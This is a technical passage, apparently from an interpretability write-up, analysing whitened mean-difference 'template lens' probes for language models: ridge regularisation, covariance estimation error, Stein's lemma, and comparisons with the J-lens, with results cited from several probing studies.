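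Such constant offsets may help explain a shortcoming that Gurnee and colleagues report. A small set of words appeared near the top of the template readouts on a large share of transcripts, despite having no evident connection to the text. The researchers removed these words from the vocabulary, which they consider effective but unprincipled. Subtracting each word's average score on ordinary text, as ec75hash's reading software does, would remove any constant offset and show how much of the problem remains.

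The second term of the expression penalises words with large mean differences. Without it, a word with a large mean difference can score higher than a word with a smaller one in the same direction, even when the activation is at the second word's mean. Suppose words A and B have mean differences of 1 and 3 on a single whitened coordinate. For a centred activation of 1, which is A's mean, the dot products are 1 for A and 3 for B, so B scores higher. With the penalty, the scores are 0.5 for A and −1.5 for B.

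The last term, log P(w), is the same for all words if each has the same number of passages. But in ordinary text, "water" is far more common than "photosynthesis". Leaving out word frequency is reasonable for finding held concepts, but it probably makes the lens worse at predicting the next word.

Cosine scoring distorts the ranking in a different way, because it divides each word's score by the length of t_w, the mean difference after multiplication by Σ⁻¹. It also divides by the length of h, but every word at a given position shares the same h, so this doesn't affect the ranking there. Take Σ = diag(100, 1) again, with mean differences of (10, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. The template vectors are (0.1, 0) and (0, 1). Both words differ from the average by one standard deviation, and both dot products have a standard deviation of 1 across the passages. Cosine scoring multiplies A's score by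 ten relative to B's. A's score then depends again on the raw size of a noisy coordinate, so A will tend to appear at the very top or bottom of the list.

Dividing each centred score by its standard deviation across the passages, √(t_wᵀ Σ t_w), removes the advantage of long vectors without this side effect. This amounts to taking the cosine after whitening. The public 13,174-entry lens and the rebuild by Gong and colleagues both divide by ordinary length instead, so their rankings may differ from the original method's for reasons unrelated to the passages.

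Gurnee and colleagues also tried applying the model's normalisation layer to the activation before projecting it. This made the final layer's readouts somewhat better at predicting the next word. Rescaling the whole activation cannot change how the words rank, so the improvement presumably came from another part of the normalisation, such as learned weights for individual coordinates.

### Evidence from other probes

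Most of the older evidence comes from probes of truth in models that are now several generations old. Marks and Tegmark used three sizes of LLaMA-2 and simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". Their mass-mean probe is the mean activation on true statements minus the mean on false ones. They also defined a whitened version that uses the within-group covariance, computed after subtracting each group's own mean. This version is Fisher's discriminant, and they prove that logistic regression finds the same direction when the groups are Gaussian with a shared covariance and the data is unlimited.

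The researchers used the whitened version only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements. When they tested a probe on a different dataset, for instance training on comparisons of numbers and testing on Spanish vocabulary, they used the plain difference. The plain difference generalised about as well as logistic regression and an unsupervised method in the two larger models, but worse than both in the smallest. These results don't test whitening directly, because the researchers never tried the whitened version on a new dataset. Their choice reflects the view that a covariance from one dataset is a poor guide to another's.

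In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) compared the two directly. They fine-tuned models to judge whether additions were correct. The models judged correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice", but when it contained "Bob" they followed a false rule that the first digit of every sum should be one higher. Mallen and Belrose then fitted probes on 4,096 of Alice's easy problems and tested whether the probes could still detect the right answer on Bob's hard ones. The results below are averaged over eight base models.

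| Prompt format | Mean difference | Linear discriminant | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Name last | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Mixture of 13 formats | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Average AUC | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The mean difference did best in every format. It differs from the linear discriminant only in ignoring the covariance, so whitening evidently hurt here. One likely cause is the shift from Alice to Bob and from easy to hard. Another is estimation error, since the largest of these models have at least as many dimensions as there were training examples, and that is too few examples to estimate the covariance matrix reliably.

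More recent results favour whitening much more strongly when the training and test data match. Sadeghi and Becker studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B with two concepts: whether an answer to a question is true, and whether a restaurant or shop review is positive. They computed a series of directions ranging from a strongly whitened mean difference to the plain one, then tested each on held-out examples from the same datasets. In all six combinations of model and concept, a whitened direction with a moderate ridge term did best, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. If the scores are Gaussian, these AUCs correspond to separations of roughly 2.5 to 2.9 standard deviations for the whitened direction and 0.4 to 1.7 for the plain one.

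In Gemma, the plain difference contained a large component that helped neither detection nor steering, much like the first coordinate in the example with S = diag(100, 1). This comparison covers only two concepts and mainly one layer per model, but the gap was wide and the same method did better every time. For steering, directions closer to the plain difference worked better in the same experiments.

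*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares mean-difference probes with logistic regression under changes of style, using medical questions in four models. The layer was chosen for its performance on textbook-style text. The gap between the methods was small in every register except notes, where the mean difference did better in all four models, by an average of 0.07 in AUC. Logistic regression only approximates explicit whitening, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison by Mallen and Belrose, but it supports the same conclusion.

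### When the plain difference is preferable

These results are consistent with each other if the benefit of whitening depends on whether the covariance of the test data resembles that of the training data. In the example with correlated coordinates, the whitened probe (1, −0.9) relies on a correlation of 0.9 between the coordinates. If the correlation in new text is zero, subtracting the second coordinate adds noise instead of removing it, and the separation falls from 2.29 to 0.74, while the plain difference still has a separation of 1. Whitening beats the plain difference in this example only when the correlation in the new text is above 0.45.

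A template lens is likely to have this kind of mismatch. Its covariance comes only from the ends of short, unfinished passages, but researchers apply its vectors to conversations, emails, code and multi-hop questions. Whitening gives a large weight to a direction that hardly varies across the passages, perhaps one that separates code from prose. If that direction varies a lot in the new text, it can dominate the score. The plain difference therefore has an advantage on text that differs sharply from the passages, provided that no single high-variance direction dominates it.

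A better solution may be to re-estimate the covariance and keep the word means. Estimating Σ requires no labels, so a researcher can use unlabelled transcripts like those the probe will be used on, then multiply the existing mean differences by the new inverse. This corrects for changes in the noise but not for changes in the mean differences. A researcher can compute the probe with no inverse covariance, with the original one and with the new one in minutes, then compare their AUC on a few hundred labelled positions from the target text.

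## What does the ridge term do, and how large should it be?

The ridge term adds λ to the variance in every direction before the covariance matrix is inverted. This limits the template vector's weight on directions in which activations barely vary. Whitening magnifies small errors in the word mean or the covariance most in those directions.

### One direction at a time

Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors u_1 to u_d, along which activations vary without correlation. The variance along u_i is the eigenvalue s_i. Adding λI leaves the eigenvectors unchanged and raises every eigenvalue by λ, so the template vector becomes

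t_w = sum over i of [ (u_i · δ_w) / (s_i + λ) ] u_i.

As λ approaches zero, the formula divides each component of the mean difference by its variance, which is full whitening. When λ is far larger than every eigenvalue, all the divisors are close to λ, and the vector points nearly the same way as the plain mean difference. Between these limits, λ is a soft threshold. Directions with a variance well above λ get almost full whitening, while directions with a variance well below it all get a weight of about 1/λ.

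The table gives the weight, 1/(s_i + λ), for three directions with variances of 100, 1 and 0.01.

| λ | Variance 100 | Variance 1 | Variance 0.01 | Largest weight ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 910 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 2 |

Real representations have many more low-variance directions than high-variance ones, so whitening has a larger effect. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) examines CLIP ViT-L/14, a model that turns an image into 768 numbers. About 95 leading directions hold roughly two-thirds of the size of its vectors. After whitening, every direction has the same variance, so those 95 hold only 95/768, or 12 per cent, of the average squared length. The other 673 hold 88 per cent, whether they contain information or noise.

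### Errors in the covariance

The covariance pools the passages for all words, so a large build can estimate it well. If activations are independent and Gaussian with a true variance of 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues of a covariance estimated from N passages in d dimensions lie roughly between (1 − √(d/N))² and (1 + √(d/N))². With 5,120 dimensions and the 2.5 million passages of a full-size build, the range is 0.91 to 1.09. With the 9,800 passages behind the 175-word panel in *Template lens*, it is 0.08 to 2.97. Inverting that covariance would give the direction with the smallest estimated variance 13 times its correct weight.

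The covariance has no inverse when there are fewer passages than dimensions. The 12-word pilot in *Template lens* used 624 passages, so at most 623 directions have any estimated variance and at least 4,497 have none. A positive λ makes the inversion possible, but it doesn't recover information about the directions with no estimated variance. The pilot's vectors δ_w have no component in those directions, since each is a combination of the same 624 centred activations.

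The mean difference for a word added later, however, will usually have components in the empty directions. The formula divides those components by λ alone, so with a tiny λ they would dominate the new vector. Anyone adding a word should therefore use the panel's covariance rather than the pilot's.

### Noise in the word mean

The word mean rests on only a few hundred passages, however large the vocabulary. If the passages for w have variance s along some direction, an average over n of them has a standard error of √(s/n). The template formula then turns this into an error in the vector's coefficient of

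√(s/n) / (s + λ).

With n = 300, the standard error of the word mean in a direction with variance 0.01 is √(0.01/300), or 0.0058. Without a ridge term, whitening divides this by 0.01, which raises it to 0.58. With λ = 1, the divisor is 1.01 and the error stays at about 0.006. In a direction with variance 100, the error after division is about 0.006 with or without the ridge term.

An error of 0.58 in a coefficient is less serious than it looks if the new text resembles the passages. The activation's own coordinate along that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the error adds about 0.058 to the spread of the score. Under full whitening every direction adds the same amount, 1/√n, whatever its variance. The difficulty is that there are thousands of directions. Suppose the covariance is exact and a perfect probe would separate w from the other words by D standard deviations. With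 a noisy word mean, the separation falls to about

D² / √(D² + d/n).

For D = 3, d = 5,120 and n = 300, the separation is 1.76, and the AUC drops from 0.98 to 0.89. With 56 passages per word, the number used for the panel, the separation would be 0.90.

Whether the ridge term repairs this damage depends on which directions contain the information about the word. Suppose 120 directions have variance 1 and the remaining 5,000 have variance 0.01, with D = 3 and n = 300 as before. The table shows the separation when all the information is in one group or the other.

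| λ | Information in the 120 loud directions | Information in the 5,000 quiet directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 0.01 | 2.44 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 2.93 | 0.28 |

A ridge term of 1 removes nearly all the harm in the left column, because it suppresses thousands of directions that contribute only noise. In the right column it suppresses the information too, and the probe becomes almost useless. Using more passages helps in both cases, because d/n shrinks in proportion.

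The case for a larger λ is stronger when the probe will be used on new text. If 1,000 of the quiet directions had a variance of 1 in the text a researcher wants to monitor, instead of the 0.01 they had in the passages, the coefficient errors in those directions alone would give the score a standard deviation of about 18 without a ridge term. Setting λ = 1 would reduce it to about 0.18.

### What high-dimensional theory predicts

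Peter Bickel and Elizaveta Levina proved in 2004 that when the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of observations, the unregularised discriminant's worst-case accuracy can fall to that of guessing. They used a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions in which the sample has no variance. On the fitted data, this is the limit of the ridge solution as λ goes to zero. A cruder rule, which divides each coordinate by its own variance and ignores correlations, keeps some of its accuracy under suitable conditions.

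With exact means and variances, the rule that ignores correlations achieves at least 2√κ/(1 + κ) of the best possible separation, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. This guaranteed minimum is 57 per cent for κ = 10 but only 20 per cent for κ = 100. Ignoring correlations is therefore a reasonable defence against estimation error when they are mild, but it can lose much of the separation when they are strong.

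This theory only partly applies to a template lens. The covariance is estimated from millions of passages, well outside the range where Bickel and Levina's warning applies, but each word's mean is still estimated from far fewer passages than it has dimensions.

Edgar Dobriban and Stefan Wager analysed the discriminant with a ridge term in 2018, letting the dimension and the sample size grow in a fixed ratio. They assumed the difference between the groups is spread at random over many directions. The limiting error rate depends on that ratio, the strength of the signal and the full set of eigenvalues. So no single λ can suit every model, layer and number of passages.

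### Ways to choose λ

The original paper, Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls λ only "a small ridge term" and gives no value. The model cards for the public builds don't give values either. The card for *Template lens* points to a provenance file that records the "lambdas". According to the card for *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, each file carries its own build record.

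For *Template lens*, the published data also allow a direct calculation. Rearranging the formula gives λt_w = δ_w − Σt_w, and therefore

λ = t_w · (δ_w − Σt_w) / (t_w · t_w).

The release includes every quantity on the right-hand side. If the stored vectors follow the formula without later rescaling, the result should be the same for every word at a layer, apart from rounding. The larger collection lacks the data for this check.

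The effect of a given λ, such as λ = 1, depends on the scale of the activations. λ has the units of a variance, so multiplying every activation by 10 requires a λ 100 times as large for the same effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B has much larger activations than Llama-3-8B, so a fixed λ could transfer badly between them. Layers of one model can also differ in scale.

The simplest way to adjust λ to the scale of the data is to set it to, say, 1 per cent of the average eigenvalue of Σ (the sum of its diagonal entries divided by d). However, a few directions with very large variance can inflate this average. If 5 of 5,120 directions have a variance of 10,000 and the others 0.01, the average is 9.8. One per cent of that is about ten times the variance of a typical direction, so this seemingly small ridge term removes most of the whitening in nearly every direction. The median eigenvalue is a better reference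 in such cases.

A researcher can also try a range of values for λ and keep the one that works best on passages left out of the fit. This takes little compute, because the eigenvectors need computing only once per layer and each new λ changes only the divisors. But the held-out passages have nearly the same covariance as the rest. Testing on them can detect noise in the word means but not the errors that appear when a direction with little variance in these passages has much more in other text, so this method will tend to give too small a λ.

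It is better to choose λ using text from the intended use. All words share one λ, so labelled examples for a few hundred words are enough to choose it, and the remaining words can be used for testing. A lens used for both reading and steering may need two values of λ, because Sadeghi and Becker found that directions closer to the plain mean difference steered better.

**Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.** Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a formula in 2004 that needs no held-out data. It replaces the estimated covariance with

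(1 − ρ)Σ + ρmI,

where m is the average eigenvalue and ρ is between 0 and 1. The formula estimates the ρ that brings this mixture closest, on average, to the true covariance. Dividing by 1 − ρ doesn't affect the direction of the template vector, so the method amounts to a ridge term of λ = ρm/(1 − ρ).

Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage corrects for noise in the covariance estimate, whereas a large template lens needs protection from noise in the word means. Suppose half the true eigenvalues are 0.1 and half are 1.9, in 5,120 dimensions with Gaussian activations. With 9,800 passages, the ideal ρ is 0.39 and λ is 0.65. With 2.5 million passages, λ falls to about 0.0025. If the extra passages came from adding words, each word mean would be as noisy as before, but the ridge term would nearly vanish. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage is therefore useful for a small build but too weak for a large one.

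**Regularised discriminant analysis**, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 1989, has two settings. One controls how far each group's covariance moves towards a covariance pooled over all groups, and the other controls how far the result moves towards a multiple of the identity matrix. Friedman chose both by cross-validation, which repeatedly leaves out part of the data and counts the classification errors on it. A template lens in effect fixes the first setting at complete pooling, since a few hundred passages are too few to estimate a separate covariance for each word in thousands of dimensions. The second setting plays the role of λ. Friedman's criterion is the classifier's error, not the accuracy of the covariance, so noise in the word means also affects it.

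### Does the covariance need the right directions?

All these methods assume that the eigenvectors of Σ identify the noisy directions, which whitening then shrinks. One can test this by keeping the eigenvalues and replacing the eigenvectors with random ones. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) ran such a test on the unembedding covariance, which is the covariance of the unembedding matrix's rows. Kiho Park and colleagues had earlier proposed that whitening by this covariance gives the natural geometry for concepts, in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular.

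If that is right, whitening should make it easier to carry a concept's vector from one language to another. Acharya and colleagues tested this in 17 models and four language pairs, three of which did not include English. Their baseline was Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that best matches two sets of points. The other method whitened the vectors with the source language's covariance, rotated them and then undid the whitening with the target language's covariance. They used a ridge term of 0.1 and repeated the test with five random seeds.

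Whitening with the real covariance beat the plain rotation in 50.3 per cent of comparisons, and whitening with the randomised covariance beat it in 51.0 per cent. The average gains were 0.0009 and 0.0010, which did not differ significantly (p = 0.95). On the non-English pairs alone, the rates were 49.2 and 50.9 per cent. Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit of whitening comes from spectral regularisation, which damps high-variance directions whatever they represent.

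The test shows only that neither kind of whitening made a measurable difference. A success rate of 50 per cent leaves hardly any benefit to explain. The randomised matrix also couldn't selectively damp the directions in which the vectors vary most, because random eigenvectors don't line up with those directions.

The ridge term may have contributed to this result. Before adding the ridge, the average eigenvalue of the unembedding matrix equals the mean squared length of its rows divided by the number of dimensions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, this average exceeds 0.1 only if a typical row is longer than about 20. With much shorter rows, a ridge term of 0.1 would flatten the spectrum, and all three methods would be nearly the same.

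We can't assume that the null result holds for template vectors, which use the covariance of activations and are meant to detect a word, not to move a concept between languages. The spectra may also differ greatly. In eight of the models that Acharya and colleagues examined, the top tenth of directions held 26 to 40 per cent of the unembedding variance and the bottom tenth held about 2 per cent, so the average variances in the two groups differ by a factor of roughly 10 to 25. But in the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a few directions dominate the variance, so the choice of which directions to shrink matters much more.

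In the first two-coordinate example from the discussion of Fisher's discriminant, whitening raised the separation from 0.25 to 1.02. Swapping the two variances in the probe, which keeps the eigenvalues but assigns them to the wrong directions, gives only 0.20. Whitened probes had a wide advantage in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, which suggests that real activation covariances would also beat randomised ones. Nobody appears to have published this control for a template lens, though it would need only one extra matrix per layer.

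Even for the unembedding matrix, the effect of whitening depends on the task. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that training on the unwhitened matrix produced features with no coherent meaning. Whitening seems to have mattered a good deal there, though this judgement is based on inspecting example words, which is weaker evidence than a measured comparison.

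Another result in *Concepts Whisper* is more directly relevant to the size of λ. For 27 grammatical, semantic and language contrasts, Acharya and colleagues computed the mean difference between the final-layer activations for paired words. They then measured how these concept vectors were distributed over the eigenvectors of the unembedding covariance. On average, the directions that accounted for the first 93 per cent of the variance contained only half of a concept vector's squared length, compared with 76 per cent for random vectors. Concept vectors were more concentrated in the low-variance directions than matched random vectors in 13 of the 17 models. The exceptions were both Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

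If word information is also concentrated in the low-variance directions of the activations, a large λ would remove it, as in the right-hand column of the separation table. But a direction can have little variance in the unembedding matrix and a lot in the activations, and Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that activation covariances may have additional structure. One could check this directly with the data in *Template lens* by computing (u_i · δ_w)²/s_i for each eigenvector u_i of Σ, averaging it over words, and subtracting 1/n, roughly the amount that noise in the word mean adds. If the remainder is near zero wherever s_i is small, a larger ridge term would remove little word information.

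## When does the probe point the same way as the model's own readout?

The J-lens uses derivatives, while the template lens uses only averages of activations. Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, gives conditions under which the two calculations produce the same vector. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues use the lemma to motivate the template formula, but they acknowledge that real activations don't satisfy the conditions exactly.

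### Stein's lemma

Let x have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and let g be a differentiable function of x that doesn't grow too fast. The lemma, named after the statistician Charles Stein, is

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)].

The gradient ∇g lists the slope of g along each coordinate. The left side averages these slopes, while the right side uses only the values of g.

The proof uses integration by parts. The Gaussian density p has the gradient ∇p(x) = −Σ⁻¹(x − μ) p(x). Moving the derivative from g to p gives

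∫ ∇g(x) p(x) dx = −∫ g(x) ∇p(x) dx = Σ⁻¹ ∫ g(x)(x − μ) p(x) dx.

The boundary term is zero because g(x)p(x) vanishes far from the mean.

For the template lens, x is the activation at the end of a random passage, and g(x) is the probability that the passage leads to w, given x. Averaging g(x)(x − μ) over the pool counts each activation in proportion to its chance of belonging to w, so the result is P(w)(μ_w − μ). Therefore

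E[∇g(x)] = P(w) Σ⁻¹ (μ_w − μ).

Without the ridge term, the right side is P(w) times the template vector. If the lemma applies, the template vector points in the direction that raises the word's average probability fastest.

The formula holds in a one-dimensional example. Suppose w occurs with probability g(x) = Φ(x), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and x is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. The slope of Φ is the standard normal density, and its average over x is 1/√(2π · 5) ≈ 0.178. w occurs half the time, and the mean of x when it does is 1.427. The formula gives 0.5 · 1.427 / 4 ≈ 0.178, which matches the average slope.

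With the ridge term, the template vector's component along an eigenvector of Σ with variance s is only s/(s + λ) times the average gradient's component.

In this derivation, g describes how often Claude's passages lead to w, which may differ from the studied model's own probability for w. To use the model's probability instead, one would replace μ_w with an average over the whole pool, weighting each passage by that probability. For single-token words this takes almost no extra compute, since the runs over the passages already produce the probabilities.

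### The last layer

At the last layer, the softmax gives g explicitly. Leaving out the final normalisation, the logit of a token w is u_w · h, where u_w is its row of the unembedding matrix. The log-probability is this logit minus log Σ_v exp(u_v · h), and differentiating it gives u_w − Σ_v p_v u_v. Multiplying by p_w turns this into the gradient of the probability itself:

∇p_w = p_w (u_w − Σ_v p_v u_v).

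The sum includes w. Taking w out of it gives

∇p_w = p_w (1 − p_w)(u_w − m_w),

where m_w is the average row of the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. In the three-token example with probabilities of 84, 11 and 4 per cent, the first token's gradient is about 0.13 (u₁ − 0.73 u₂ − 0.27 u₃).

Averaging over the pool and applying Stein's lemma gives

t_w ≈ u_w − c_w, with c_w = E[p_w Σ_v p_v u_v] / E[p_w].

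The template vector should therefore be close to the word's unembedding row minus a weighted average of its competitors' rows. The average gives more weight to activations where the word is plausible. After "She poured herself a cup of", the main competitor of "coffee" is "tea", so the subtraction cancels much of what their two rows share.

In the fern example, the mean difference for "photosynthesis" contained as much topic as expectation of the word. Whitening would remove this leaked topic completely if activations were Gaussian and the topic coordinate had no effect of its own on the word's probability, because the average gradient would then have no topic component. Same-topic negatives are useful to the extent that these conditions don't hold.

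Gong and colleagues write the normalisation as Γh/r, where Γ contains a learned gain for each coordinate and r is the overall scale of h. Each logit's gradient is Γu_w/r with the component along h removed, because rescaling h doesn't change the normalised vector. The J-lens ranks tokens using Γu_w and drops r, which is the same for every token.

### How the J-lens differs

At an earlier layer, the gradient of the word's probability also includes the Jacobian of the remaining layers. The J-lens direction, J_ℓᵀu_w, uses an averaged Jacobian and leaves out the softmax. Gurnee and colleagues call this deviation from the gradient slight, but it changes the vector.

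A change that raises every logit by the same amount does not affect the probabilities and contributes nothing to the average gradient of g, but it is part of every J-lens vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* describes the J-lens vector as the steepest first-order steering direction across contexts. Moving in this direction increases the token's average logit fastest, whether or not the logits of competing tokens also rise.

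The two averages also weight contexts differently. The factor p_w(1 − p_w) is 0.25 when p_w is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when p_w is 0.001. The gradient of g therefore comes mainly from contexts where w is a real possibility. The J-lens weights all positions equally, including those where w is very unlikely. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that this mixes positions where the model does very different things, and that some of the Jacobians are noisy or point to unrelated tokens.

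Yan and colleagues found that the J-lens worked better in Qwen3-8B when they used only some of the position pairs. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept appeared among the J-lens's top ten tokens. The average over six tasks was 18.7 for the ordinary J-lens and 22.1 when they kept only the fifth of position pairs with the strongest effects. They selected pairs by the strength of the effect, not by the probability of a particular word, so their method only partly resembles the weighting in the template lens.

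The third difference is that the J-lens also averages over effects on later tokens, while a template vector concerns only the next word. This difference seems to matter less. When Yan and colleagues kept only each position's effect on its own output, the count fell from 18.7 to 17.1. Gurnee and colleagues report that their main results hold when the J-lens ignores later tokens.

Yan and colleagues use Stein's lemma to write the J-lens as a regression. If activations are Gaussian and the output depends on h alone, the average Jacobian equals the least-squares slope for predicting, from h, the final-layer activation averaged over the present and later positions. The J-lens vector for w is then the slope for predicting w's average score over those positions. The template vector is the slope for predicting the 0/1 label in the ridge regression described earlier.

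### One Gaussian per word

Readout directions can also be derived from word means without Stein's lemma. Suppose, as in the earlier model for ranking words, that the activations before each word w are Gaussian with mean μ_w and the same within-word covariance S. Then the exact probability of w given an activation h is a softmax of the linear scores (S⁻¹μ_w) · h + b_w, where b_w is a constant for each word.

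The model's output at the last layer is also a softmax of linear scores. Adding one vector to every row raises all the scores equally and leaves the softmax unchanged. If the model's probabilities match the formula for every h, its rows must therefore be u_w = S⁻¹μ_w + a, with the same vector a for every word. Subtracting the average row, weighted by word frequency, removes a:

u_w − ū = S⁻¹(μ_w − μ).

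The within-word version of the template vector then exactly equals the centred unembedding row. The constants b_w have to match too. A model without output biases could produce them from a part of the activation that barely changes.

Stein's lemma requires all the activations together to follow a single Gaussian distribution, whereas the second route requires a separate Gaussian for each word. A finite mixture of Gaussians with different means and the same covariance is never exactly Gaussian. Both assumptions can therefore hold exactly only if all the word means coincide, which would leave no difference between words for a probe to detect.

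Both conditions nearly hold when the word means lie close together relative to the spread within each word. The probabilities then hardly vary across the pool, so the competitors' average c_w is almost the same for every word and acts as a common shift. Σ is also close to S, so the two routes give nearly the same direction.

If the means are far apart, the results can differ even when the pool looks Gaussian. For example, suppose a single coordinate has a within-word variance of 1, and the means of thousands of words follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 9. The pool is then practically Gaussian with variance 10. For a word with mean m, the second route gives m and the template formula gives m/10. The difference, 0.9m, is the average of the means of the competing words, those that are plausible in this word's passages.

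This explains why the total covariance shrinks the coordinates that best distinguish words by the factor 1/(1 + θ). Along such a coordinate, only similar words remain as competitors, so most of the word's row cancels.

### When activations are not Gaussian

Without the Gaussian assumption, integration by parts gives

E[∇g(x)] = −E[g(x) ∇log p(x)].

The score function, ∇log p(x), points towards higher density. *Learning CNN Filters via Generalized Stein's Method* (2026) proves the identity for any continuously differentiable density, provided both averages exist. For a word w, the right side is P(w) times the average of −∇log p over the word's passages. For a Gaussian, −∇log p(x) is Σ⁻¹(x − μ), which is whitening. For other distributions, whitening can give a very different result.

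If g(x) = Φ(x) again, but x comes from two equally likely clusters at 3 and −3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, then g is almost flat within each cluster and the average gradient is only 0.0046. The whitening formula gives 0.166, 36 times as much. This is the average slope between the clusters, since g rises by almost 1 over a distance of 6. It is a good estimate for an edit that moves x from one cluster to the other, but a poor one for a small change in x.

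In one dimension the error affects only the vector's length, but in more dimensions it can also change its direction. For example, suppose x₂ is a second, independent standard normal coordinate and g = Φ(x₁ + x₂). Equal small changes to x₁ and x₂ have the same effect on g, so the average gradient points along (1, 1). The whitening formula gives (0.161, 0.030), which is about 34 degrees away. In a language model, x₁ might separate code from prose, and the template vector would then give x₁ too much weight if used to measure local effect.

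With one Gaussian per word, the score function can be written out, and the average gradient becomes

P(w) S⁻¹ (μ_w − m̄_w).

Here m̄_w is the average of all word means, weighted by how probable each word is in the passages for w. This expression has the form of the template formula, with the within-word covariance and with the mean of likely alternatives in place of μ. It provides a theoretical reason to use same-topic negatives, because words on the same topic are usually the most likely alternatives.

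For the direction alone to be right, a weaker condition can be enough. Suppose g depends on x only through one weighted sum β · x, known as an index. Its gradient then always lies along β. David Brillinger showed in the early 1980s that least squares recovers the direction of β when x is Gaussian. Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan extended this in 1989 to elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipsoids. For these distributions,

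E[x − μ | β · x] = Σβ · β · (x − μ) / (βᵀΣβ),

where the last dot product and the denominator are single numbers. Multiplying by g and averaging gives a multiple of Σβ, and the inverse covariance turns this back into a multiple of β. The tails can be much heavier than a Gaussian's, as long as the covariance exists.

When w has only one serious competitor v, its softmax probability depends on a single index, the dot product of the hidden state with u_w − u_v. With several competitors, an elliptical distribution of hidden states keeps the probe in the span of the differences u_w − u_v, one for each competitor v, but doesn't guarantee that the probe combines them in the right proportions.

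Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object to Yan and colleagues' Gaussian argument because transformer activations have heavy tails, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. These heavy tails are well established, but the paper doesn't measure how far they separate the average Jacobian from the regression slope. A distribution with heavy tails in all directions could still be elliptical, but extreme values in a few fixed coordinates are a more serious violation of the Gaussian assumption.

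Yan and colleagues compared the two layer by layer in Qwen3-8B. They report that the non-Gaussian error shrinks towards the output, as does the error from approximating the remaining layers by a linear map. They also add the squares of the two errors, but the total is hard to interpret because one is an error in predicted activations and the other is a difference between slopes, so they have different units.

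These measurements used ordinary text, so they don't establish how well the formula works on template passages. Very large activations occur mainly at the first token of a text and at some delimiters, and the end of a passage is rarely one of these positions. But the passages are designed to cover thousands of words and many topics, which could produce separate clusters. The error for w is P(w) times the average of ∇log p(x) + Σ⁻¹(x − μ) over the word's passages. Non-Gaussian structure elsewhere in the pool affects the error only if it changes that average.

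### Information at other positions

So far the word's probability has depended only on the activation x at one position. In a transformer, later layers also read the activations at earlier positions, which we can call z. If G(x, z) is the model's probability of w, a probe that sees only x can at best estimate g(x) = E[G(x, z) | x]. The gradient of this average has two parts:

∇g(x) = E[ ∇ₓG(x, z) | x ] + E[ G(x, z) ∇ₓ log p(z | x) | x ].

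The first part is the causal effect of changing x while z stays fixed. The second part arises because a different x usually comes with a different z. Stein's lemma converts the template vector into the average of the two parts' sum, while the J-lens measures effects of the first kind.

For example, let x and z each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. Suppose that raising z by one unit raises the word's probability by 0.1, and that x has no effect. The slope of g is still 0.08, so the probe responds to x even though editing x would not change the word's probability.

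This explains how a template vector can score the answer highly before any layer has computed it, as Gurnee and colleagues observed in some cases. For the question whose answer is "red" and whose unstated middle step is Mars, an early activation at the last position may contain only hints that the text is about planets and that the answer is a colour. The details that identify Mars may still be at earlier positions. Passages written for "red" contain such hints more often than most other passages, so the vector for "red" gives the hints positive weight and can score highly on them alone.

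The tuned lens can do the same, because it is trained to use any early sign of the final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that its linear map was close to the identity in roughly the first third of the layers. Nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant offset, which is the same for every input.

After the last layer, the next token's probability depends only on the activation at that position, so the second part disappears for single-token words. The final-layer template readouts still predicted the next word less reliably than the J-lens readouts predicted the next token. For single-token words, information at other positions can't explain this, but non-Gaussian activations and the missing intercepts might.

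For words of several tokens, the second part remains even at the last layer. Later positions don't use that layer's output at this position, so changing it can affect only the word's first token. The causal directions for "New Zealand" and "New York" are therefore identical there. Apart from estimation error, any difference between their template vectors comes only from information in the activation about text the model has already read.

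Gurnee and colleagues suspect that adding causal measurements to the method would reduce premature answers, but they don't specify a procedure. One option is to add independent Gaussian noise ε with variance σ² per coordinate to x, leave z alone, and record how the probability of the whole word changes. Stein's lemma then applies to the noise, with no assumption about the activations:

E[∇ₓG(x + ε, z)] = E[G(x + ε, z) ε] / σ².

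This works for words of any length, because you can append the word to the passage and calculate its probability. Estimating thousands of coordinates this way would take many runs, so getting the gradient by backpropagation would usually take less compute.

### Which directions the J-lens favours

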